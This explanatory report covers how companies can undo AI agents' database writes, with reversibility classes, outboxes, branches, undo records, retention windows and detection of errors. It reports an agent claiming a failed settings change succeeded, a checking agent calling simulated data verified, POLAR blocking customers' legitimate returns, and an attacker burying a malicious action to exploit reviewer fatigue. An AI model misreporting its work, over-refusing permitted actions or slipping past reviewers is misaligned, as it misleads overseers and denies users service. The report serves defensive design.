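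| Another tool compensates, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| The tool affects an outside party | 0 |

Before a write runs, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. The tested version refuses any write that scores below 0.80. With a weight of 0.95, a compensation that loses 10% of the value scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails. If the write also sends an email, the score is 0, however easy the rest is to undo.

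Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models on the airline tasks. It fell for five of the six models on the retail tasks, including a drop from 0.46 to 0.21 for gpt-oss-120B. In retail, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately request.

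Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding a way to undo changes. In a separate test with one model, POLAR could use only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version refused almost every write, yet it raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. An agent that makes many wrong changes may score better simply by making fewer changes. The reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, so the results give little reason to prefer POLAR's score to a simpler rule.

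### Whether restorable writes should run without approval

Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, an agent makes R1 changes first and notifies someone afterwards. The main argument is that this saves the reviewer's attention for changes that are harder to undo. Anthropic similarly argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions as a form of oversight that goes beyond simply approving or rejecting.

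Asking for too many reviews can also help an attacker. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action among harmless ones, using the same assumed fatigue curve as before and a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When it sent 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

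Saving the prior state also helps with errors that no reviewer could have foreseen, such as granting longer payment terms to a customer who becomes insolvent two days later.

A restorable write can do serious harm before anyone restores it, which is the strongest objection to classifying writes by whether they can be undone. An agent that enters the wrong bank details for a supplier has changed only one field, but the company may pay an invoice into the wrong account that evening. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore classifies actions by impact as well as reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi likewise don't intend their classes to replace an assessment of severity.

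Impact is hard to label too. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge the same 125 actions. The cautious one considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87.

Notifications also help only if somebody reads them. If a manager ignores 200 notifications a day, a wrong value may stay in place until a customer complains. By then an outsider has seen the value, so the write no longer meets the conditions for R1.

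It seems reasonable to let a write run without approval if it changes only a few records, the old values are safely stored, nothing outside the database reacts to it, and it can't do much damage before the next routine check. How many approvals this would save in a real company is unknown.

### The payment-terms change, effect by effect

Applied to the example, the three approaches would give roughly these results:

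| Effect | Reversibility Classes | *Revisable by Design* | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the customer list | R0 | Idempotent | No score needed |
| The terms change to 60 days, with the old values saved | R1 until an outsider learns of it | Reversible | Close to 1 |
| The system emails 200 customers | R4 | Compensable | 0 |
| Five wrong invoices enter the accounts | R2 | Compensable | Depends on the loss assigned to a credit note |
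| Five customers receive those invoices | R4 | Compensable | 0 |

Without a saved copy of the old terms, the change would be R3 if staff could find the terms in the contracts, and R4 if no record of them existed. The three staff edits have no class because the agent didn't make them, but they complicate restoring those records.

The single call that the manager approved is harder to classify. A call takes the highest class that applies to any of its effects, so counting the emails would make it R4. But Waghmare and Sufi's specification classifies a data change with incidental notifications by how recoverable the data is, and reserves R4 for messages that the call is meant to deliver. On that reading, the call could be R1, and the agent could have made the change on Monday without asking anyone. However, the specification also forbids using a saved copy to lower the class of an automation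 that the write triggers, which would rule out R1. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

The company could avoid the problem by sending the emails separately from the update. The change of terms then stays restorable until any emails or invoices go out, and sending the emails becomes an R4 action that needs its own approval.

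## Holding an approved change back before it takes effect

If the company sends the emails separately from the update, it can also send them later, and anyone who spots the mistake before then can delete them. Cancelling an approved action before its release is the easiest way to undo it, because no customer has seen anything and nobody has to write a correction. But this works only if the release comes some time after the approval, and the company usually has to add that delay deliberately.

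### A delay before sending

Gmail's Undo button is the most familiar example of this kind of delay. *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023) explains that users have five seconds by default to cancel a message and can extend this to 30. After that, the message can't be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Thirty seconds is enough to notice a missing attachment, but it wouldn't help with an out-of-date field in a customer record.

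Billing systems allow longer delays. Stripe's *Status transitions and finalization* describes how the payments company's invoices start as drafts, which users can edit only until they are finalised. If automatic collection is on, Stripe notifies the business's software about the new draft, waits an hour after that software confirms receipt, and then finalises the invoice and tries to collect payment. The business can set a longer wait or pick a finalisation date, and *Schedule invoice finalization to send or charge an invoice in the future* explains that the draft stays editable until that date. Once the invoice is final, the business can change the amount only with a credit note.

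An hour's delay would not have stopped the five wrong invoices from going out, since nobody found the error until Thursday. If the company had scheduled all of that week's invoices for Friday, someone could have corrected the due dates on the drafts. A delay has to last longer than it takes to find the error, and the company can only guess that time, perhaps from how long it took to find past mistakes.

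A delay also doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the change. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes queuing the waiting actions for a person to review in batches. Emails wait as drafts and meetings as tentative calendar entries. In one example, a recruiting agent queues 17 actions in an hour, including eight email drafts and five changes to candidates' records. Miclchen estimates that a reviewer could skim them in three to five minutes, or 11 to 18 seconds per action, which is probably too fast to check a customer's terms against a contract.

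### An outbox for the whole task

With a simple delay, each message goes out when its own delay ends. An outbox stores all of a task's outgoing effects and releases them only after the task has finished and passed a check. In a common version, the software saves each message as a row in a database table, in the same transaction as the related data change. If the transaction rolls back, the database discards the message too. Otherwise, a separate program sends it later.

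Holding an approved change until the end of the run can help because evidence of a mistake often appears before then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the run's record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of these cases the agent did nothing about it. The delay is useful only if something checks the evidence before the change is released.

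Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that makes such a check. Cordon intercepts an agent's tool calls and treats everything the agent does for one task as a single transaction:

1. When the agent changes a local file, Cordon writes the change to a separate copy, called shadow state. The agent sees its own changes there, but nobody else does.
2. When the agent tries to send something out, Cordon puts it in the outbox.
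3. Throughout the task, Cordon records which results the agent used to produce which later ones.
4. At the end, Cordon checks the changes, the outgoing effects and the links between them against the company's rules. It then applies and releases everything, or discards it. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.

Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a password-like key, summarises them, and drafts a message to colleagues from the summary. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Cordon can block the message because its record connects the message to the key, even if the summary no longer reproduces the key exactly.

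Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An agent without protection committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that only show up across several steps, which Cordon is built to detect, so the result doesn't show that Cordon would stop every harmful effect in other workflows. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

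When a reviewer approved everything, the average workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, an increase of 23%. The longer time includes the wait for approval, but a real manager would rarely answer within six seconds.

Another system, Atomix, holds back only some changes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The bookings can be cancelled, so Atomix makes them at once and gives the agent the real confirmations. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the transaction to further actions, waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to end, and checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If nothing has, it sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and deletes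 the email. It can also hold back changes such as local file writes until the end.

The researchers ran 500 trials in which the task broke down or became invalid before the email was due to go out, for example because a tool failed or the data changed. Atomix sent none of these emails, and in another 500 trials it sent every email it should have. A method that compensated afterwards sent 400 of the 500 emails that should have been held back. Two older methods also sent none once the researchers adapted them to the email tool, but that took 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

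Atomix depends on someone having classified each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately gave tools the wrong class, 17 of 200 irreversible actions took effect when they should have been held back. Atomix also can't release several emails as a unit. If the mail server failed permanently after sending 130 of the company's 200 emails, the other 70 customers would not get theirs. The current version is a prototype that runs as a single process.

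Neither system would have held the emails in the payment-terms example with the setup in place on Monday. Both control only the calls that pass through them, and the business system sent the emails automatically when a field changed. To hold the emails, the company would first have to switch off that automation and give the agent a separate tool for sending email.

Even then, the 12 wrong emails would probably have gone out with the rest, since the task ran without a fault. In tests of similar cases by Mohammadi and colleagues, Atomix let through all 22 changes that were technically in order but wrong in substance, then stopped them all after the researchers added a check written for those errors. Catching the 12 emails would require a check that compares the customer list with the contracts, and a company that had thought of it could have run it before asking the manager for approval.

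### A branch or a buffer

An outbox holds messages, but a company can also hold back changes to the data itself by letting the agent work on a branch, a separate version of the database that shares all unchanged data with the original. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database that runs in a web browser, gives a minimal example. The agent starts with a one-row table, creates a branch, and adds a second row there. A query on the branch returns both rows, while the main table still has one. Merging the branch adds the new row to the main table, and dropping the branch discards it.

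A branch lets people see what a change does before it takes effect. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent sorts customers into loyalty tiers by payment history. Tests on the branch show that almost everyone is in the lowest tier, so the agent goes back to an earlier branch, tries different thresholds, and merges the version that passes. For the payment terms, the company could produce next month's invoices on a branch and see when the money would come in. It would first have to disconnect the branch from the mail system, or the test might email customers.

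Agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). Current databases don't handle such heavy branching well. Ang and colleagues found that the database Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but reading data became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's reads stayed fast, but it took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. These tests imitate agents that may try out thousands of versions, so a company that makes one branch for each approved batch would probably hardly notice either delay.

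Merging is likely to be harder for such a company, mainly because staff may edit the same data before the branch is merged. If they change a customer's terms to 45 days and the branch has 60, someone has to decide which value to keep. The benchmark doesn't test this because nobody else edits the data during its tests.

A buffer is a simpler version of the same idea. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning-service business whose employees upload forms after each job. An agent decides whether each form updates an existing record or needs a new one. A wrong decision can overwrite a good record, which could affect what people get paid. CJ Combs, the consultant who helped set this up, added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer and looks for duplicates and signs of overwriting. An employee gets a notification and can undo the mistake.

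This arrangement is cheap and a small business can understand it, but the article gives no figures on how many errors it catches. IT Brew compares the buffer to a backup folder, so the buffer may store copies of records that are already live. If so, a payroll run could still use a wrong record before the employee reacts. To prevent this, the buffer must keep new records out of the live data until someone has dealt with the warning.

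### A trial on a few customers

The company could also apply the approved change to a few customers and wait before applying it to the rest. Unlike the other designs, this one allows real effects during the wait, but only for those few customers.

If the company picks 10 of the 200 customers at random, the chance that the first is correctly included is 188/200. If it is, the chance for the second is 187/199, and so on down to 179/191 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 53% chance that the trial contains none of the 12 wrong customers, and so a 47% chance that it contains at least one.

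| Customers in the trial | Chance of at least one wrong customer | Wrong customers on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 94% | 2.4 |

Somebody must still recognise the error. If staff recognised it in half of the trials where it appeared, they would catch it in a trial of 10 about 23% of the time. Customers are unlikely to report it, because few would complain about getting an extra month to pay. If the trial finds nothing, the company may be overconfident about the other 190.

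A trial is much better at finding errors that affect every record. If the agent had entered 600 days instead of 60, the mistake would have been visible in any customer's record. A trial on one customer could also have shown that changing the terms sends an email, if someone had checked the outgoing mail.

Choosing the customers deliberately can improve the odds. If the company had started with those whose records were oldest, it would probably have included some of the 12. But someone would have had to suspect the old records first, and that person could have checked them directly.

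### What can change during the wait

Holding a change back delays its effect, and how much the delay matters depends on the effect. The 188 correctly included customers would lose little by hearing about their new terms on Friday instead of Monday, but a warning about a suspicious payment can't wait that long.

The agent's next step may also need something that doesn't exist until the change is released. For example, Stripe creates the web address where a customer can pay only when it finalises the invoice, so an agent that has to send the customer that link must wait until then. If the agent treats a held action as complete, it can make new mistakes. miclchen gives the example of an agent that writes a follow-up referring to an email that hasn't been sent yet. Atomix's "queued" reply addresses this, as long as the agent takes it into account.

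The longer a change waits, the more likely it is that the data behind it has changed. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team whose shared budget has room for one more purchase. While an agent's request waits for a manager's approval, another purchase uses up the budget. If the system checked the budget only when the agent made the request, the manager's approval would push the team over its limit, so the system has to check again when it releases the purchase.

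Tying the approval to a data version catches such changes only in the data that the version covers, and it also blocks many approved changes that are still safe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this with 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. Just before each write, they made another change, which was sometimes harmless and sometimes made the write unsafe. Checking that the record's version hadn't changed blocked the write in 80% of the harmless cases, while checking the specific conditions that made the write safe blocked none of them. Neither check let through an unsafe write that those conditions covered. The researchers chose the mix of harmless changes, so the rate at a company would probably differ.

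However, the list of conditions can have gaps. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that no condition covered, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three but missed the two that came from changes in other tables.

For the payment terms, the conditions might be that the customer is still on 30 days and is not insolvent. A company could combine the two methods by releasing the records that haven't changed at all and sending the others back to the manager along with what changed. On Thursday, the manager would have had to look at only a few records.

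The feedback an agent gets after a blocked write also affects whether it tries the write again. In the same study, four small models retried the unsafe write in 48% of cases when the feedback contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6% when the feedback included the failed condition and the current value.

### Errors that appear only after release

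A hold gives new information time to arrive. If the company had held the whole change until Thursday, it would have known about a customer that filed for insolvency on Wednesday, but not about one that filed on Friday. It can't hold every change indefinitely in case more news arrives.

People notice some errors only because the change has taken effect. Perhaps someone found the 12 customers because the due date on an invoice looked odd. If so, holding the invoices back would have delayed the discovery until after their release. A trial batch can reveal such errors earlier, but only if the signs appear among the few customers in the trial.

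Once an email or invoice has been sent, the company cannot cancel it and has to compensate for it. The company may still be able to restore the customers' terms, but only if it knows what they were.

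## What must be recorded for a change to be reversible

On Thursday, someone at the company has to find out which terms the 12 customers had on Monday morning. They may be able to check the database's transaction log, an audit log and an undo record. People often call any of these "the log", but only the undo record is meant for restoring data.

### Three records that people confuse

A database records each change in a transaction log before altering its main data files, so that after a crash it can complete the transactions that had committed and drop the others. The log entries are in a technical format and don't include approvals or reasons, and the database usually reuses their space once it no longer needs them. An administrator with a full backup and every later part of the log can rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment. The company could do this on a separate machine and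 look up the old terms there, leaving the live data alone. This is a sensible fallback, but it's a laborious way to find 12 numbers, and it works only if someone arranged to keep the backup and the log.

An audit log is meant to show who did what, but logs vary a lot in quality. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates coverage (whether the actions that matter appear in the log) from fidelity (whether the log keeps enough detail to reconstruct each action). If a log records an agent's database calls but omits the query arguments and the data returned, it has good coverage, but nobody can tell from it what happened.

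A log that records every argument may still be no use for repairs. Monday's call contained only the new value, 60 days. With the approval attached, the log could be used to prove that the agent changed 12 customers it shouldn't have, when it did so and who agreed to it, but it wouldn't contain those customers' previous terms. The agent wrote in its request that the previous terms were 30 days, but that was its own description of the data and could have been wrong for some of the customers.

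An undo record contains the old values as the database held them, the rows they belong to and a way of writing them back. Waghmare and Sufi require the audit log to include a reference to the saved copy whenever a system treats a write as restorable because of that copy. The person doing the repair also needs permission to write the values back, which logging does not provide.

Research on agents has paid more attention to auditing than to undoing. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* labelled by operation, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing and 27 with rollback. The rollback count is an estimate, since in a second, blind labelling of 236 of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as rollback. The 27 also include works on reverting a fact in an agent's memory and on compensating for a half-finished workflow, so fewer than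 27 deal with undoing a committed effect such as a payment, which is closer to what the company needs. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds, how much data it loses or what it costs.

The gap between 269 and 27 is too wide for labelling errors to explain. But the survey covers research on agents with lasting memory, not products in use, so it can't show how many companies can reverse what their agents do.

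### An entry for one customer

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that keeps a simple undo record for each file operation: its type, the file's path, the time, a unique identifier and the file's previous content. This may be enough for a developer who notices a bad edit within minutes. An undo record for customer data needs more, because colleagues also edit the data, other systems react to it, and the person who repairs it days later may know nothing about the agent's task.

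The table shows a suitable entry for the wrongly included customer whose terms staff later changed to 45 days. The customer's number, 1147, is invented.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and affected row | Monday 10:42; customer 1147, payment terms | Locating the change |
| Old value | 30 days, read from the database | Putting it back |
| New value | 60 days | Checking whether the agent's value is still there |
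| Data version | 18 before, 19 after | Detecting later edits |
| Agent and user | Billing agent, run 512, started by a sales assistant | Telling the agent's edits from other people's |
| Approval | The manager, Monday 10:40; 60-day terms for 200 listed customers; emails not mentioned | Establishing what the manager agreed to |
| Tool arguments | Update tool; 200 customer identifiers; 60 | Reconstructing the call |
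| Basis for the change | Customer group "key account", last updated 14 months earlier | Tracing the error to its source |
| Idempotency key | 512-1147 | Letting the service recognise a repeated request |
| Triggered effects | Email 3301, sent Monday 10:45 (added afterwards) | Listing what the old value won't undo |
| Restoring action | Set the terms to 30 if the version is still 19, otherwise refer to the manager | Making the repair without guesswork |
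| Expiry | 180 days after the write | Deciding when to delete the old value |

On Thursday, the customer's record would be at version 20 or above. Before anyone overwrote the 45 days, the company could tell from that number alone that someone had edited the record since the agent did.

The basis for the change is easy to leave out because restoring this one customer doesn't require it. *Always-On Agents* argues that every action should link to the records that justified it. If one of those records later proves wrong, people can identify a limited set of decisions to repair. Here, the company could look up every other change that relied on the same out-of-date field, including changes nobody has complained about.

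Some effects that a change triggers happen after its log entry is created, such as an email sent three minutes after a record is updated. The program that sends the email has to add it to the entry later, using the identifier of the original write. Without that identifier, someone will have to match emails to changes by time and customer, which is error-prone when several things happen on the same morning.

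An undo record also needs a defined scope, because a write can change more than its target. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a version control system, did not fully restore a merge that had been in progress. In another, a tool created a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, and deleting the table left behind an internal table that SQLite uses for the numbering. That leftover table is empty and probably harmless, but the equivalent in a business system could be a credit limit that the software recalculates whenever the payment terms change. An undo record that covers only the terms would leave out the limit.

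### Saving the old values with the write

If the software saves the entry after the write has committed, a crash in between leaves a change with no undo record. If it saves the entry beforehand and the write then fails, the record describes a change that never happened. Where the company controls the database, it can avoid both problems by putting the entry and the write in one transaction:

1. The software opens a transaction and locks the 200 rows, so that nobody else can change them for the moment.
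2. It copies the current terms and version numbers into a table of undo records.
3. It changes the terms to 60.
4. It commits, which makes the new terms and the undo records permanent together.

If any step fails, the database rolls back all of them, so the company isn't left with a misleading record or a change it can't undo.

OpenDev keeps its undo list in memory and also tries to save it to a file, but the agent carries on if the save fails. That is reasonable for a programmer who also has version control. With customer records, the agent would be making changes when it could not save the information needed to reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi's rule that a write counts as restorable only once the old values are safely stored is better for these records.

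Many companies rent their business software and can reach it only through the supplier's interface, which may not let them save the old values and make the change in a single transaction. In that case, they have to save the old values, confirm that the copy exists and then make the change. A colleague may edit the record in between. If someone changes a customer's payment terms from 30 to 45 days just after the software has saved "30", the undo record is already wrong when the agent makes its change. Checking the record's version number at the moment of the write prevents this, if the interface supports it.

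The database can also keep old versions of every row. In a history table, also called a temporal table, each version has a start and an end time. When someone updates a customer's record, the database moves the old version to the history and marks when it stopped being current. Staff can then query the customer list as it stood on Monday at 9:00. Some databases do this automatically, and in others programmers can build it with triggers.

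A history table captures everyone's edits, while a log inside the agent's tools captures only changes made through those tools. OpenDev's operation log, for example, misses files that change as a side effect of a command, such as a list of dependencies rewritten when a package is installed. OpenDev therefore also takes a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design in which software copies the affected data before any action it has classified as destructive, including database writes, so a classification error could leave an action without a copy. A history table doesn't depend on classifying actions correctly, but it normally contains no approvals, tool arguments or emails, so the company still needs the rest of the entry.

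Some systems go further and store only events, such as "terms changed from 30 to 60", and calculate the current state from them. These systems never overwrite an event, so every earlier state remains available. *Always-On Agents* describes an agent runtime built this way and notes that its log keeps growing, with no way to clear out old entries. Converting an existing billing system to this design would also be a large project, and hard to justify just for undoing an agent's mistakes.

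### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change customer records may also be able to change or delete the undo records, either by mistake or because someone has planted instructions in the data it reads. The Replit user got his data back because the deletion hadn't also destroyed the means of recovery. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) divides the data an agent reads and writes into four stores and places the audit logs outside them, under the control of the software that runs the agent.

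Protecting the undo record from the agent conflicts somewhat with saving it in the same transaction as the change, which normally requires keeping it in the same database as the customer data. The company can resolve the conflict with permissions. A trigger or a separate program writes the undo record under its own account, and the agent's account has no right to edit or delete it. Another program regularly copies the records to storage the agent has no password for. The backups need the same separation so that the agent can't delete them.

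People should also be able to read the records when the agent is switched off, which it may well be after a serious mistake. *Springdrift* (2026) describes software for long-running agents that includes a separate program for reading the log files without any connection to the running agent. The software also saves the agent's complete state in version control, so an auditor can compare any two points in time. For the payment terms, this might show what information the agent had on Monday.

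Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents anyone from altering or removing old ones for a set period. A hash chain makes tampering visible even on ordinary storage. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, which is a short code calculated from that entry's data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different hash. If someone changes the old value recorded in entry 50 from 30 to 45, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51.

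Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash after entry 50, or cut off the last few entries. To detect this, the company can send the latest hash to an outside party every hour and later check the log against those hashes. A hash chain can't reveal that the software failed to record a change or recorded a false value. It also can't restore a value that an intruder has destroyed, so it doesn't replace a second copy.

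Permanent records also create a problem when a customer is entitled to have personal data erased. *Always-On Agents* points out that they make deletion harder, and that research hasn't reconciled permanence with deletion. A partial solution is to keep the old values in a separate table and put only their hashes in the chain, so the company can delete a value and leave the chain intact. But payment terms take only a few values, so anyone could work out the value behind a hash by trying 14, 30, 45 and 60. To prevent this, the software can append a long random number to each value before hashing it, and delete that number along with the value.

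### How long to keep the old values

An undo record is useless if the company deletes it before anyone notices the error. Suppose the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 days, so an unnoticed error has the same chance of being found each day, however long it has been there. The share of errors still undiscovered after W days is then e^(−W/10). If the company keeps undo records for 15 days, it will find e^(−1.5), or about 22% of errors, too late to undo them. Keeping the records for 30 days reduces this share to e^(−3), or about 5%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46 days.

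In the earlier worked example, a reviewer missed 140 wrong writes. About 31 of them would be discovered too late for a 15-day window, and about 7 too late for a 30-day window.

The exponential assumption underestimates how often errors are discovered late. Some are found only when a customer disputes a bill or an accountant closes the year. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that nine errors in ten still take 10 days to discover on average, while the tenth takes 100.

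| Undo window | Missed if all errors average 10 days | Missed if one in ten averages 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 22% | 29% |
| 30 days | 5% | 12% |
| 90 days | 0.01% | 4% |
| 180 days | Practically none | 1.7% |

A company that sets the window from its own experience can easily make it too short. In the slower scenario, the true average delay is 19 days. But if the company counts only the errors it found within 30 days, it will calculate an average of 8.6 days and conclude that a 30-day window is generous. The company should also count errors that people found after the window closed, even though it could no longer restore the data.

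Old payment terms take up little space, so there's no strong reason to keep them for 30 days rather than 180, apart from any duty to delete personal data. This doesn't apply to large files, which take up much more space. OpenDev limits how many operations its undo list holds, on the grounds that users rarely go back further than the last dozen or so.

Some business software already keeps old values for much longer. Salesforce, a widely used system for managing customer records, offers two levels of history, according to Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail*. Field History Tracking covers up to 20 fields for each type of record and keeps their history for 18 to 24 months. The history is available for 18 months as standard and for 24 through the programming interface, according to *Resolving Field Tracking Visibility Issue*, a support page from PTC, another software company. Field Audit Trail covers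 up to 200 fields and keeps their history until someone deletes it, but users can access that history only through the programming interface.

Both periods are far longer than any window in the table, so a company that uses Salesforce is more likely to lose the old terms because nobody chose payment terms as one of the 20 tracked fields than because the history expired. If the agent logs in with an account that staff also use, the history won't show which edits were the agent's.

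### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those for remote biometric identification. An agent that updates payment terms for business customers would probably not be one of them. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For traceability, these must include events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system works. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs they control. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisations that use the systems to do the same for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

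None of these rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The rules will generally cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

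The three articles don't require anyone to keep old values or to be able to restore them. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to believe a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. Suspending use stops further changes but doesn't undo earlier ones.

A rule for US securities firms comes closer to requiring an undo record. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once obliged broker-dealers that kept electronic records to store them in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they have had an alternative, which the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes. A firm may use a system that keeps a complete audit trail with:

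- every modification and deletion
- the date and time of each action
- the identity of the person responsible, if applicable
- whatever else the firm needs to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

The SEC's reasons for the change, published in the Federal Register (2022), suggest caution about append-only storage. Firms had been keeping unalterable copies only to satisfy the rule, while working from other systems that were easier to search. Even SEC staff usually asked for records from the working systems, unless they suspected someone had altered those records.

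The SEC rejected a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls" because it wanted examiners to be able to test whether a firm can produce a modified or deleted record in its original form. A company could test its undo records the same way, by picking a few of last month's changes and trying to recover the old values.

The audit trail must cover automated actions as well as human ones. But the SEC added "if applicable" to the requirement to record a person's identity after a commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. A firm might therefore comply without recording who approved an agent's change. The rule also applies only to the final records that firms must keep. A broker's list of the day's trades needs an audit trail once it becomes the official daily record, but the firm need not keep one for each update during the day.

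A broker-dealer could satisfy the rule by producing Monday's value when an examiner requests it, even if nobody at the firm had the permission or the software to restore that value in the live system.

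## Finding the error and deciding who may reverse it

The company could have a complete undo record for all 200 customers and still leave 12 of them on the wrong terms for months, because the record doesn't show which changes were mistakes. Somebody has to notice the error and trace what it has affected. Then somebody with the right authority has to approve the reversal.

### How errors come to light

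The check that takes the least work is to read the data back after a write. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with tools that return a success message without doing what was requested. It separates exact checks from learned ones. An exact check tests something true of every correctly working system, such as that reading a record returns the value just written, so a failure points to a real fault. A learned check is based on patterns in past responses and can raise false alarms.

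A read-back can succeed even when the change is wrong. In an example from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do office work, a user wants automatic email replies switched off. The agent picks the right account and tool but saves text where the system needs a yes-or-no value. The system treats any non-empty text as "yes", so the replies stay on. The agent reports success and quotes the saved value and update time as evidence.

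The 12 customers' records would also pass a read-back, since they contain the 60 days the request specified. To find these customers, the company needs a program that tests its data every night against a business rule, such as "only customers whose contracts allow 60 days have 60-day terms".

Another method is reconciliation, which compares two records of the same thing. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes comparing the audit log with the changes in the data. Every change must match an approved and executed action in the log, and every such action must match a change. If an agent has permission to update one customer and the update lands on another, the comparison finds an unexplained change on the second customer and a missing one on the first. But it would find nothing wrong with the 12, because the log and the data match. To catch those errors, the data must be compared with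 a source independent of the agent's request, such as the signed contracts.

Alerts about unusual values need no second source, but many will be false. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer approved 140 wrong writes and 9,800 correct ones. An alert that flags 70% of the wrong writes and 2% of the correct ones would produce 98 true alarms and 196 false ones, so only a third would be real. Flagging only 1% of the correct writes would raise that share to half.

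Complaints are more reliable evidence, but customers mostly complain about errors that hurt them. If the agent had cut 12 customers' payment terms from 60 days to 30, the company would probably have heard about it as soon as the invoices arrived.

### Whether the agent can find its own mistake

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives little reason to rely on the agent that made the change to spot the mistake, even though it has the history of the task. Across the paper's 95 failed runs, the earliest mistake that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through, which left plenty of time to correct it. In 72% of the runs, contrary evidence appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one checking agent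 noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by retrying or changing the plan. No response completely removed the bad state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next step but kept the false assumption that caused the problem. Restoring the agent's state to the point just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

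The study covered mostly research and web tasks, and none of the failures affected a shared or outside system, so it can't show how well agents repair customer records. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. In 59% of the 88 runs that had human labels, the mistake Claude picked was within one step of the one a human annotator picked, although the human annotators were answering a slightly different question.

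Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested agents on desktop tasks in which mistakes change stored data. They collected 619 failures by six agents, such as choosing records from the wrong year. They then had each agent resume its own unfinished work from points up to 25 steps after the mistake, without warning it that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a problem in 44.0% of cases when it resumed five steps after the mistake, the highest rate in the test. The other five agents stayed below 33% at every starting point.

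Full recovery was rarer. Even with three attempts at each task, no agent completed more than 25.5% of them at any takeover point. Runs in which the agent recognised the error succeeded only slightly more often than the rest (15.6% compared with 12.2%), because agents often identified a problem and then left the affected data unchanged. Newer models may do better. Training on examples of successful recovery raised the rate at which one small model recognised errors from 19.9% to 35.2%.

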